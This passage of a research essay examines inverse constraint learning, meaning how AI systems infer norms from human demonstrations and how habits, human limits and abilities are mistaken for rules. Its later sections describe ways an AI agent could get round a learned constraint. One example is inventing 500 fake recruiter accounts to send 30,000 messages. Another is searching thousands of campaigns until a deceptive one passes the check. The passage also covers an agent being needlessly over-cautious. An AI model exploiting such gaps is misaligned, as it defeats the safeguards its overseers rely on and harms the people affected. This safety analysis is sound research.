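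Hart also imagines an outsider who watches a busy street and learns that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. He treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while the drivers treat it as a signal to stop. A learner with recordings of Mia's office is in the outsider's position. It can predict that nobody will email after six, and can even calculate what the office gives up as a result, but it has no evidence about whether anyone thinks late emails are wrong.

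Suppose a new colleague emails the whole team at eight in the evening. The team probably has a rule against evening emails if someone takes him aside and he apologises, but only a habit of not sending them if people reply the next day without comment. The content of the criticism matters too, because people also criticise each other for being unwise. A friend may tell you to step back from the kerb even though there is no rule about where to stand. Similarly, "You'll be exhausted tomorrow" sounds like advice, while "we don't do that to each other here" sounds like a rule.

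### What people expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sorts regular behaviour by what it depends on. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains, she treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions, which concern two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are about what other people do, and normative expectations are about what other people think one ought to do.

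In her account, a social norm depends on both. Mia would follow it because she expects her colleagues not to email after six and believes they think she shouldn't either. A convention or a fashion depends only on what others do. A custom depends on neither, as when everyone puts up an umbrella in the rain to stay dry. People may also follow a moral rule whatever others do or expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes the related point that normative beliefs match behaviour only when people have this conditional preference for conforming and believe that others will conform.

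| Why Mia doesn't email after six | If her colleagues start emailing at eight | If she learns that nobody would mind | If one colleague emails at eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom: she wants her dinner | She still doesn't | She still doesn't | She doesn't object |
| Convention: she does what the others do | She starts | She still doesn't | She doesn't object |
| Social norm: the others refrain and expect her to | She starts | She starts | She objects |
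| Moral rule: she thinks work should stay out of people's evenings | She still doesn't | She still doesn't | She objects |

The recordings would be identical in all four cases. Bicchieri's conditions separate the social norm from the convention, but Mia's custom and her moral rule respond to both changes in the same way. To separate those two, we need to ask, as Hart does, whether she objects when somebody else does it.

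A social norm can also lapse when people's expectations of one another change, so a constraint learned from old recordings can go out of date.

### Values and failures to pursue them

The trouble with habits is an instance of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants. The other is a planner p, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. If π is the agent's policy, then

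π = p(R)

The learner observes a person's policy π and tries to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. The result holds even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings of their behavior wouldn't help.

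For example, Mia may value free evenings and plan well. She may care only about fast projects but have a habit that stops her from considering email after six. She may want nothing and act entirely by reflex. Or she may want the opposite of what she seems to want, and be so bad at getting it that she always makes the worst choice.

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last two explanations, which most people would reject as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any complete explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. "She wants nothing and does π" adds almost nothing to a description of π, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the program only slightly longer, so a sensible explanation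 and its opposite are about equally simple.

This reasoning assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

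In their poker example, Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites, but she acts sensibly on her beliefs in both cases, so the example doesn't need an absurd planner. Examining how she reached her decision might show which aim she has, but if Alice is human, that would mean interpreting what happens in her brain.

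Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think learning systems will need them too.

### What a known reward repairs

Inverse constraint learning usually assumes a known reward r. If the assumption is right, the learner can dismiss the idea that Mia wants nothing, or that she wants projects to run late. But her behaviour now depends on the reward, the prohibitions C and the planner:

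π = p(r, C)

The one-line proof also applies to C. For any set of prohibitions, some planner produces exactly Mia's behavior. A good planner under a ban on late emails behaves just like a planner with a six o'clock habit and no ban.

Researchers usually work around this by also assuming how the demonstrator plans, either perfectly or with random errors. Suppose that emailing at eight is worth one unit more than waiting, and that Mia chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Without a ban or a habit, she would wait on 27% of evenings. Her chance of waiting 20 evenings in a row would be about four in a trillion, so under these assumptions, a learner that considers only free choice and a ban would infer a ban with near certainty.

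Suppose the learner also considers habit, and starts with a 60% probability that Mia chooses freely, 30% that she has a habit and 10% that there is a ban. She would never email after six under either the habit or the ban. Twenty evenings without an email make free choice very unlikely, leaving the habit at about 75% and the ban at about 25%. Another thousand such evenings would leave those figures unchanged.

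The learner could look at how Mia behaves where no norm applies. If she still writes her reports in a slow old program when a faster one is on her computer, the learner should give more weight to habit as an explanation. But this assumes that she is as habitual about email as about software, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Evidence from breaches

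A few reactions to a late email can distinguish a norm against late emails from a habit of not sending them, even when a thousand evenings without late emails can't. Suppose Mia's colleagues would object to half of all late emails if there were a norm, and to 5% if there were only a habit. One objection raises the probability of a norm from 25% to 77%, and a second, independent objection raises it to 97%. If the first late email gets no objection, the probability falls from 25% to about 15%.

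Reactions are worth examining because social sanctions and pressure typically keep norms in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. The sender's later behaviour is also informative. If he apologises and starts scheduling his messages for the morning, he seems to accept the standard himself, although he may only want to avoid being told off again.

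Compliance that requires a large sacrifice is weaker evidence. If Mia loses a bonus because she won't email at eight, we can probably rule out inertia, but anxiety or a strong dislike of working at night could also explain her refusal. Comparing groups can show whether the restraint is a practical necessity. If the office next door does the same work and emails until midnight, the work doesn't require people to stop at six, though the difference may still be a matter of convention or fashion. Groups that behave alike may still be following a norm, since nearly every society forbids murder.

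Exceptions can reveal what a norm is for. If staff email at eight when the company's website has failed, but not when an email would win a client sooner, they may have a norm that protects evenings from anything that can wait. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, point out that a rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. A colleague who phones at eight about something trivial obeys the letter of a ban on late emails, but may annoy the others just as much as an email would.

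Most of this evidence lies outside demonstrations, because researchers usually define them in a way that leaves out other people's reactions. Researchers also often discard breaches or treat them as noise. In *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens inferred constraints from forgone reward, as is usual, and tested what happens when some simulated demonstrators ignore the constraint. The overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.86 when every demonstrator obeyed, 0.81 when 10% did not, 0.67 at 20% and 0.40 at 30%. They consider the method robust to violations in up to 20% of demonstrations, though it had already lost some accuracy at that level.

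Scheutz and Little's learner would change more abruptly after a breach. It is designed on the assumption that everyone it observes follows the norms, so a single email sent at eight would lead it to classify late emails as permissible. On Hart's account, the same email followed by a reprimand would be good evidence that late emails are not permissible.

Adding apologies to the recordings wouldn't be enough on its own. An apology takes time and doesn't finish a project any sooner, so a learner looking for forgone reward might infer a rule requiring apologies without connecting it to the late email. To make that connection, the learner would need some model of what apologies are for.

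Some researchers teach norms more directly. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) describes a simulated robot that learns from a teacher's instructions and evaluations of its behavior. It learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable to enter, rather than how to move through each one. Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, worked on a method that learns norms from ordinary text and distinguishes what is normal from what is normative. Evaluations are more promising for tacit norms than instructions or text, because the teacher only has to recognize a breach and no one has to state the norm.

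### Penalties that people trade off

If Mia's colleagues sometimes email at eight in an emergency, a hard ban on late emails doesn't fit their behaviour. A penalty that they weigh against the benefits might. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a similar case, a driver deciding whether to break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, MESC-IRL, takes the known reward and estimates what has to be subtracted from it to explain the demonstrations:

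constrained reward = known reward − learned penalty

Each penalty is a weighted sum of features. In the experiments, these were the square an agent occupied, the direction it moved and the colour of the square. The method compares how often each feature appears in the demonstrations with how often it would appear under the current estimate of the penalties. If the simulated agent steps on blue squares more often than the demonstrators do, the method raises the penalty for blue.

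Glazier and colleagues tested this on small grids with simulated demonstrators. When the constraints were hard, the method matched the demonstrations about as well as Scobee and Sastry's method and inferred no more false constraints. It also rarely inferred false constraints when the true constraints were soft and 10% of moves went astray. But the researchers counted only false constraints, not missed ones, arguing that demonstrations may not reveal constraints that never bind. A method that misses many constraints could therefore still score well on this measure.

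The penalties also transferred to new grids. In 50 trials, Glazier and colleagues rearranged the coloured squares and the forbidden locations, then supplied 50 new demonstrations. An agent that started with penalties from the old grid learned faster and ended up with more reward than one that started from scratch.

The experiments provide less evidence about how people trade off norms in emergencies. Breaking a constraint carried a penalty of 50 and an ordinary step a penalty of 4, so it was better to walk up to 12 extra steps to avoid breaking a constraint. Few detours on a 9-by-9 grid are that long, so the demonstrators would seldom have had a good reason to break one deliberately, and these soft constraints probably worked much like hard ones most of the time.

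A penalty also doesn't explain why someone avoids an action. If Mia emails at eight only when it's worth at least five units, the method could give late emails a penalty of five, whether a norm or a habit is holding her back. Glazier and colleagues do convert penalties into what they call the probability that something is constrained:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ)/σ))

Here σ measures how much the rewards vary. An action with no penalty gets a probability of 27%, and an action with a penalty equal to σ gets 50%. The figure is a rescaled penalty, not the chance that a norm exists.

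### Rules that override other rules

Norms can also conflict. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine a neural network that learns how to act with a system that writes constraints as logical rules. As their extended abstract, *Symplex* (2025), describes, the method follows the familiar loop of penalising a well-rewarded action that appears in no demonstration, then retraining. In each round, the logical system also generalises from that action to a readable rule, such as "an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road". Newer rules carry larger penalties.

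In their main example, a simulated car learns to stay on the road. The researchers then add demonstrations in which a pothole blocks the way and the demonstrator drives round it. The car learns a rule against entering the pothole, with a larger penalty than the rule against leaving the road. It has to break one of the two rules, so it leaves the road briefly and then continues to its goal, whereas hard constraints would have left it stuck.

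Deane and Ray report that their method learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods in a traffic simulation. The pothole case shows that the method can represent an exception, but it involves only one conflict, and the newer rule happened to be the one that should take priority. The order in which rules are learned is generally a poor guide to their importance. If an assistant that favors newer rules learned first that Mia's office doesn't email after six, and later that the office answers clients within an hour, the assistant would start answering clients at eight in the evening, even if her colleagues thought their evenings mattered more.

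Other researchers set priorities among norms differently. Scheutz and Little describe an earlier method in which each norm has a weight, estimated from observed behaviour, and an agent that cannot satisfy every norm breaks those with the least weight. This method was feasible only in small domains. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) presents a method that treats each norm as a separate objective, partly because an earlier approach required tuning penalties by trial and error and retraining whenever the norms changed.

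Readable rules may help most with telling habits from norms. Deane and Ray's method doesn't make that distinction itself, and would turn a habit of not emailing after six into a logical rule as readily as it would a norm. But somebody in the office could read "sending an email after six is invalid" and reply that they just go home then. In *Symplex*, a person can reject a proposed rule or supply an example that suggests an exception, which adds evidence that was missing from the original demonstrations. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, Deane reports that such interaction led to more accurate rules sooner in a Pacman game, and that a formal user study supported this result.

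### Whether inherited habits deserve respect

One reply to the whole objection is that a learner needn't separate habits from principles, because a long-standing habit may be wise even if nobody can say why. Edmund Burke defended inherited "prejudice" on these grounds in 1790. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people did better to draw on what earlier generations had learned.

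The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it for two days before baking. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, so a cook who only boiled it might notice nothing wrong for years while the remaining cyanide slowly harmed her family. A learner that scored cooks on speed would infer a ban on baking the manioc early. The learner would be right to obey that ban, even though the cooks may have been following a custom they couldn't explain.

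Unnecessary caution can also do little harm. If delaying an email needlessly does one unit of harm and breaking a real norm does 50, Mia's assistant should wait whenever the probability of a norm is above about 2%. But an assistant that applied this rule to every habit in the office would copy hundreds of pointless delays, which together might do more harm than the norm violations it avoided.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related idea that apparent biases may be sensible ways of saving mental effort in the environment where they developed. They think this would be extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A habit may have lasted because it served a purpose that people don't share now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* says that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

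Many hospitals went on telling patients not to drink anything after midnight before an operation, long after research had shown that most could safely drink water until two hours beforehand. A learner trained on recordings of careful nurses would have inferred this obsolete ban on giving patients water, and the nurses would have confirmed it.

Prejudice is a more serious problem, because it can pass every test for a norm. From 1924, the main American association of estate agents had a code of ethics that barred members from introducing people into a neighbourhood if their race or nationality would lower property values there. Agents gave up commissions to follow this rule and could expect criticism from colleagues if they broke it. The rule would qualify as a norm under both Hart's test and Bicchieri's.

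The manioc custom and the estate agents' rule differ in who suffered from mistakes. A family that skipped the waiting became ill, so communities had some chance of keeping the practices that worked. The agents' rule harmed mainly the families it excluded, who had no say in it. Recordings of the agents would show the commissions they gave up, but not the families who never saw the houses.

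## Human limits mistaken for human restraint

People also stop because they get tired, run out of time or lack the means to go on. Ruth, a recruiter, writes to software engineers who haven't asked to hear from her. She never sends more than 60 messages a day, although each extra message would slightly improve her chance of filling a vacancy. There are at least three possible explanations:

- She follows a norm against mass solicitation, and thinks recruiters shouldn't flood a profession with messages nobody asked for.
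- She follows a norm against impersonal messages. She won't write to anyone until she has read their profile and found a reason to think the job would suit them.
- She follows no norm. She types every message by hand, each one takes eight minutes, and her working day has 480 minutes.

Her records look the same in all three cases. But suppose her company uses them to train an AI agent that can send 60,000 messages a day:

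| Why Ruth stops at 60 | 60,000 copies of one message | 60,000 messages, each written for its reader |
|---|---|---|
| Norm against mass solicitation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Norm against impersonal messages | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Limits of typing | Permitted | Permitted |

If a norm against mass solicitation allowed 200 messages a day, it would never affect Ruth, because she only has time for 60.

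A learner's inference then depends on whose abilities it uses to work out what else Ruth could have done. If it uses the agent's abilities, it will find that she passed up 59,940 useful messages and infer that the 61st is forbidden. If it uses Ruth's abilities, it will find that she did as well as she could and infer no limit. If the norm allows 200 messages, both inferences are wrong.

Chou and colleagues give their learner a model of how the demonstrator moves and the limits of its controls, and restrict the alternatives to paths that the demonstrator could have followed. That is reasonable for a robot whose motors come with a specification, but no such specification exists for Ruth's patience or attention. Less able demonstrators also reveal less. Chou and colleagues had more trouble finding better paths for a simulated car with a limited turning circle than for robots that moved more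 freely.

Small mistakes about ability may do little harm. Zhang and colleagues analyse a learner that knows the form of the constraint but has to estimate how the demonstrator's actions change its state. If ψ̂ stands for the estimated model and ψ for a slightly different one, then

‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ S · ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + a second-order term

Here z is the learner's solution, which includes the constraint, and S measures how sensitive that solution is to the model. A small error in the model therefore shifts the constraint roughly in proportion. But the bound holds only if the error is too small to change which limits are binding. Believing that Ruth could have sent 60,000 messages is a far larger error, and it changes which limit seems to be stopping her.

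### Finite conduct fits many rules

The philosopher Saul Kripke discussed a more general version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. In his example, a man who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he may always have meant "quus", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All his past sums fit both rules. The sceptic argues that nothing in the man's past behaviour or in his mind settles which rule he meant.

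In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom uses a related point against the idea that following a rule is just behaving regularly. Any finite stretch of conduct fits many regularities, and which future acts would be mistakes depends on which regularity is taken as the rule. Ruth's records fit "at most 60 messages a day", "at most 60 a day when typing by hand" and even "at most 60 a day until 2030, then any number".

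One reply is that the man is disposed to say 125 if asked, as is nearly everyone else. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, that they have no disposition to add numbers too long to take in, and that what someone would do isn't the same as what they should do. Ruth's dispositions would still be useful evidence in practice. If she and other recruiters would refuse to use software that sent 60,000 messages a day, that would suggest a norm. But her records don't show how she would react to such software, and she may not know herself.

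Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies on the community. We say that someone is adding if their answers agree with ours often enough. This helps less with 60,000 messages a day, because recruiters who have never been able to send that many may not have agreed on whether or when to do it.

Other philosophers reply that some rules are more natural than others. David Lewis held that some properties mark real similarities between things, and that we should prefer interpretations that use them. This favours addition over quus, because addition treats all numbers alike while quus changes abruptly at 57. Preferring simpler rules has much the same effect. Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity because it can only help us choose between hypotheses, and his sceptic denies that there is any fact for those hypotheses to be about.

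A learner only has to guess well, not answer the sceptic. Favouring natural or simple rules is a sensible way to guess, and it would rightly exclude the rule that expires in 2030. But all three of the original explanations for Ruth's 60 messages are natural and fairly simple. A learner that favoured the simplest would probably choose the limits of typing, since that explanation needs no norm.

### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

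*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a demonstrator's abilities can become part of a learned constraint. In the paper, the failure set contains the states in which the forbidden thing has already happened, such as a vehicle hitting a tree. The backward reachable tube contains the states from which a given system can no longer be sure of avoiding the failure set.

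Suppose a truck is heading for a wall at 20 m/s on a road too narrow to turn on. If its brakes slow it by 2.5 m/s each second, it needs 20² / (2 × 2.5) = 80 metres to stop. The failure set contains only the collision, but the tube also contains every state in which the truck is closer to the wall than its stopping distance. A car that brakes twice as hard needs only 40 metres, so its tube is smaller.

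Formally, if F is the failure set,

safe set = states from which some way of acting keeps the system out of F forever, whatever the disturbances

BRT(F) = all other states

Disturbances are outside influences such as wind, and the definition assumes the worst ones possible.

Lemma 4.1 compares two demonstrators with the same goal and abilities, one who has to stay out of the failure set and one who has to stay out of the whole tube. It states that exactly the same policies are best for both. A policy that is certain to avoid failure can't enter the tube, because no policy can be certain to avoid failure from there. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, because the failure set is inside the tube.

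So a truck driver who objects only to hitting the wall drives just like one who thinks it is wrong in itself to be within 80 metres of a wall at 20 m/s, and observing more safe journeys would not distinguish them. This holds only if the driver guards against the worst disturbances, since a driver who relied on luck might get that close at that speed and still avoid the wall.

Theorem 4.2 shows that an idealized learner recovers the tube after one round of the usual inference loop. Both the demonstrator and the learner maximize reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, but only the demonstrator obeys the true constraint. The learner starts with no prohibitions, so the bonus leads it to visit every state at least occasionally. It then trains a classifier to tell its own states from the demonstrator's. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

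ĉ(s) = log( ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s) )

where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the demonstrator visit s. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so for states inside it the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. The proof assumes that the demonstrator sometimes visits every state outside the tube, so the scores there are finite. The states with infinite scores, which the learner treats as forbidden, are therefore exactly the tube.

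The proof also requires a perfect optimizer, a perfect classifier and a constraint that can be any function of the state. Its most demanding assumption is that the demonstrator visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues accept that this is hard to guarantee in practice, and point out that demonstrations of many tasks only need to cover the safe states collectively. If the demonstrations miss a safe state, that state also gets an infinite score, and the learner forbids even more than the tube.

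Other kinds of learners can also forbid the steps leading up to a failure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a simulated half-cheetah may not pass a certain position, but its actions change its position only gradually. Of the higher-scoring variations their method selected, none were past the limit at the first step and 83% were past it at the last. The method raises the average penalty across the whole variation, so it can also penalize early steps that stayed within the limit.

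The tube is useful if the robot that will use the constraint has the same abilities as the demonstrator, because it shows when to brake as well as what not to hit. For this reason, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* builds on the result to describe a safety filter, which keeps the system out of the tube while changing a controller's commands as little as possible. The motivation is to prevent failures that are hard to define formally, such as tailgating. In four simulated tasks, the filter performed about as well as one trained with correct safety labels.

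### An experiment with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested their result on two simulated cars, each described by its position and heading. Both normally moved forward at a speed of 0.6. The agile car could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5 in either direction. For the less agile car, both limits were 0.7. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis. A circular obstacle of radius 1 was in the middle of the space.

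These numbers make a large difference near the obstacle. When facing it, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, just faster than the strongest possible push of about 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push can drive it into the obstacle from further away.

The researchers trained simulated experts that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' two-player game on each car's demonstrations. Separately, they computed each car's true tube on a grid of eight million states.

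The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself, while the less agile car's tube was larger. The constraint learned from each car's demonstrations looked much like that car's tube, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to states that the demonstrations didn't cover. Earlier research often used agile systems, and they think this gave the impression that the method always finds the failure set.

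### Moving a constraint to a system with different abilities

Qadri and colleagues didn't train a car with the other car's constraint. They argue about transfer from the relations between the tubes, assuming that the cars share the same states and laws of motion and differ only in how strongly they can steer and change speed. For a very agile, a moderately agile and a less agile car,

F = BRT(very agile) ⊂ BRT(moderately agile) ⊂ BRT(less agile)

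A constraint learned from a less agile car therefore makes a more agile one too cautious. A car using a constraint learned from trucks would stay at least 80 metres from a wall when travelling at 20 m/s, although it could stop in 40 metres.

Something similar could happen with Ruth's records. Suppose she thinks nobody who replies to her should wait more than two days for an answer. She can answer 20 people a day, so if more than 40 are waiting, somebody will wait too long. She therefore stops sending new messages when the backlog approaches 40. A learner could infer that a backlog above 40 is forbidden, and an agent with that constraint would also stop there, even if it could answer 20,000 people a day.

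The very agile car's constraint is just the failure set, and transferring it to a less agile car is harmless. By Lemma 4.1, a less agile car that plans ahead to avoid the failure set behaves as if it were avoiding its own tube.

Qadri and colleagues also say that a moderately agile car's constraint makes a less agile car too cautious. I don't think this follows if the less agile car can do nothing that the other can't. From any state where the less agile car can be sure of staying safe, it can follow a path that never enters its own tube. That path also avoids the moderately agile car's tube, which lies inside the less agile car's. For example, a truck that starts braking 80 metres from the wall, as it must anyway, never enters the car's tube.

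So the result predicts too much caution only when the new system can do things the demonstrator couldn't. Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which measures how much reward a particular system can still earn from each state. Compared with a reward function, a value function makes planning easier but is harder to reuse on a different system.

Some researchers have successfully transferred constraints between simulated robots, but these experiments barely test the problem. Anwar and colleagues learned a limit on position from a simulated ant and applied it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simpler "point" robot. Both performed about as well as an expert. With constraints from two comparison methods, the robots never broke the limit, but they earned less reward than a robot trained to ignore it. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*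 (2023) repeated these transfers with a newer method, which did slightly better than one earlier method and much better than two others.

Disabling two of the ant's legs makes it less capable, and the theory predicts no harm from a change in that direction. The point robot has a different body, but Anwar and colleagues retrained the constraint for it using only position, because the ant's other measurements were specific to the ant. This also removed the information about speed and posture that would have made the ant's tube differ from the forbidden region.

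### Acts that no demonstrator could perform

A more capable agent might also be too permissive. Qadri and colleagues' result doesn't show this. It needs a separate argument, about acts and states that were out of every demonstrator's reach:

1. A better-rewarded act is evidence of a prohibition only if the demonstrator could have performed it.
2. If no demonstrator could have performed an act, the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether it's forbidden.
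3. A learner that prefers the fewest constraints that explain the data will then permit the act.
4. A more capable agent can perform it, and will do so if it earns more reward.

*United States v. Jones* (2012) shows how a real norm could be missing from behaviour in this way. Police once seldom followed a suspect everywhere for weeks, because it took too many officers. In *Jones*, they had used GPS to track a man's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". A learner given recordings of detectives from 1980 and an accurate model of their budgets would have had no reason to infer a norm against weeks of constant tracking. Yet Alito thought people expected the police not to monitor someone's every movement for that long when investigating most offences.

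The third step of the argument is the weakest, because not every learner permits what it hasn't seen. The learner in Theorem 4.2 forbids every state that the demonstrator never visited. But this protects people only if the learner's description of the world can distinguish the new act from what the demonstrator did. Suppose Ruth's records list the number of messages sent from each account. An agent could invent 500 recruiters, open an account for each and send 60 messages a day from every one. Each account's record would match Ruth's, but the agent would be sending 30,000 messages a day.

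If the constraint is a neural network, it will still give a score to situations far from the demonstrations, but how it was trained may affect that score more than anything the demonstrator did. Zhang and colleagues trained constraints on the same demonstrations in different ways, then measured what share of the moves in a separate, lower-quality set of recordings each constraint permitted:

| Training signal | Moves permitted for one simulated ant | Average error across five robots |
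|---|---|---|
| True constraint | 77% | – |
| Optimality conditions only | 99% | 23 percentage points |
| Invented violations only | 0% | 53 percentage points |
| Both | 68% | 12 percentage points |

The robots' abilities were the same throughout, so this wasn't a test of transfer. It does show that the same demonstrations can produce a constraint that permits nearly everything or one that permits nothing.

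Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the largest set of policies a learner can guarantee to be safe consists of mixtures of the demonstrated policies. For any policy outside that set, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. For example, suppose the constraint depends only on the average number of messages a day, and Ruth's colleagues average between 20 and 60. The guarantee then covers only averages from 20 to 60. An average of 61 falls outside it, just as 60,000 does. An average of 10 does too, because a rule that recruiters must average at least 20 would also fit the records.

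An agent can be both too cautious and too permissive. For example, the one trained on Ruth's records might refuse to let 41 people wait for a reply, but send messages from 500 invented recruiters.

### Separating norms from abilities

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only what all the constraints forbid. They leave this for future work. Suppose four recruiters work in a profession whose norm allows 200 messages a day, and the learner wrongly assumes that all of them could have sent as many as the agent:

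| How the recruiter works | Could send per day | Sends per day | Learner forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types every message | 60 | 60 | More than 60 |
| Dictates messages | 110 | 110 | More than 110 |
| Has a team of assistants | 300 | 200 | More than 200 |
| Uses bulk-mailing software | 5,000 | 200 | More than 200 |

All four constraints correctly forbid sending more than 200. Two recruiters with very different abilities stop at that number, which is also good evidence that it is a norm. If the records covered only the recruiters who type and dictate, the learned limit would be 110, which reflects how fast someone can talk.

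When one demonstrator can do everything the others can and more, combining all their constraints is in theory no better than learning from that demonstrator alone, because its tube (the states from which it cannot avoid failure) lies inside all the others. Combining helps more when the demonstrators have different strengths, for example if one car brakes well and another steers well. Neither method removes limits that all the demonstrators share, so if the agent is faster than all of them, the learned constraint may still include some human limits.

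Keeping only what every constraint forbids also makes the result as permissive as the least scrupulous demonstrator. If the recruiter with the bulk-mailing software ignored the norm and sent 5,000 messages, the learner would forbid only sending more than 5,000. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of five learned constraints independently missed a tenth of what is truly forbidden, the combined constraint would miss about 41% of it.

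Researchers could instead raise one person's abilities by giving Ruth the bulk-mailing software. If she still sent 60 messages, typing speed couldn't be the reason, though habit might be. If she sent thousands of messages but wrote each one for its reader, that would be evidence that she follows the norm against impersonal messages. Her first week might be misleading, however, because people often learn they have gone too far only when others complain.

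Qadri and colleagues consider one other repair, which is to learn constraints from features that don't depend on ability. For the simulated cars, one such feature is position alone. A car driving directly away from the obstacle can safely be right beside it, even if it turns slowly. Demonstrations that included such moments would show that the position is permitted, so the learned constraint would be closer to the obstacle's real edge.

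The number of messages Ruth sends depends on how fast she types. Her typing speed doesn't affect whether a message mentions something from the reader's own work, or how many unwanted messages the reader receives that day. A constraint based on these two features would transfer better to a faster agent. But somebody still has to choose them, which is hard when the norm is tacit.

Some norms also take human abilities into account. Drivers should leave a two-second gap partly because people need time to react. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second could follow more closely at the same risk, so a constraint based only on the risk of a crash would let it do so. The driver in front might still object, because she can't tell how quickly the machine will brake.

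Even well-chosen features may take values that no demonstration contains. An engineer might receive three messages a day if every recruiter in Ruth's profession sends them by hand, but 3,000 once thousands of agents are at work. Even if the learner correctly tracks how many messages each engineer receives, the recruiters' records would not show how many are too many.

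## Searching for plans against a learned constraint

A learned constraint can also fail when everyone agrees where the limit is. Suppose recruiters must never falsely tell an engineer that a colleague recommended them. The lie would bring more replies, so Ruth's records show her forgoing replies to avoid it, and a learner infers the rule from this. Its model of the rule mistakenly allows only one in 1,000 campaigns based on a fake recommendation.

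That error rate would hardly matter if the agent drafted only the kind of campaign Ruth runs, because she almost never considers lying. But an AI agent might draft thousands of campaigns, discard those that the constraint flags, and run the remaining one that it expects to get the most replies.

### Rare errors and many attempts

If each of n harmful plans slips past the constraint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

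1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.001 and shows how the answer changes when the constraint makes the same mistake on similar plans.

| Harmful plans | Independent errors | Same error within each group of 100 | Same error on every plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Correlated errors make a failure less likely but larger. On average, ten of the 10,000 plans get through in every column, but when the constraint makes the same error on every plan, either all 10,000 get through or none do. If a company runs many copies of an agent with the same constraint, they will all make the same errors.

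The agent will choose a harmful plan that passes the constraint only if it also earns more reward than the safe plans. Suppose ten campaigns with fake recommendations and 10,000 honest ones pass. If the fake recommendations bring no more replies than honesty, the campaign with the highest reward will be dishonest only about 0.1% of the time. If they always bring more, the agent will choose a dishonest campaign whenever one passes.

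Unfortunately, norms that inverse constraint learning can find are likely to be in the second situation. The method infers a prohibition from the reward that a demonstrator gave up, so breaking the norm usually earns more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a similar point about faulty rewards. In its examples, the states with false rewards are exactly those the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if the faults were scattered at random.

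### The nearest unblocked strategy

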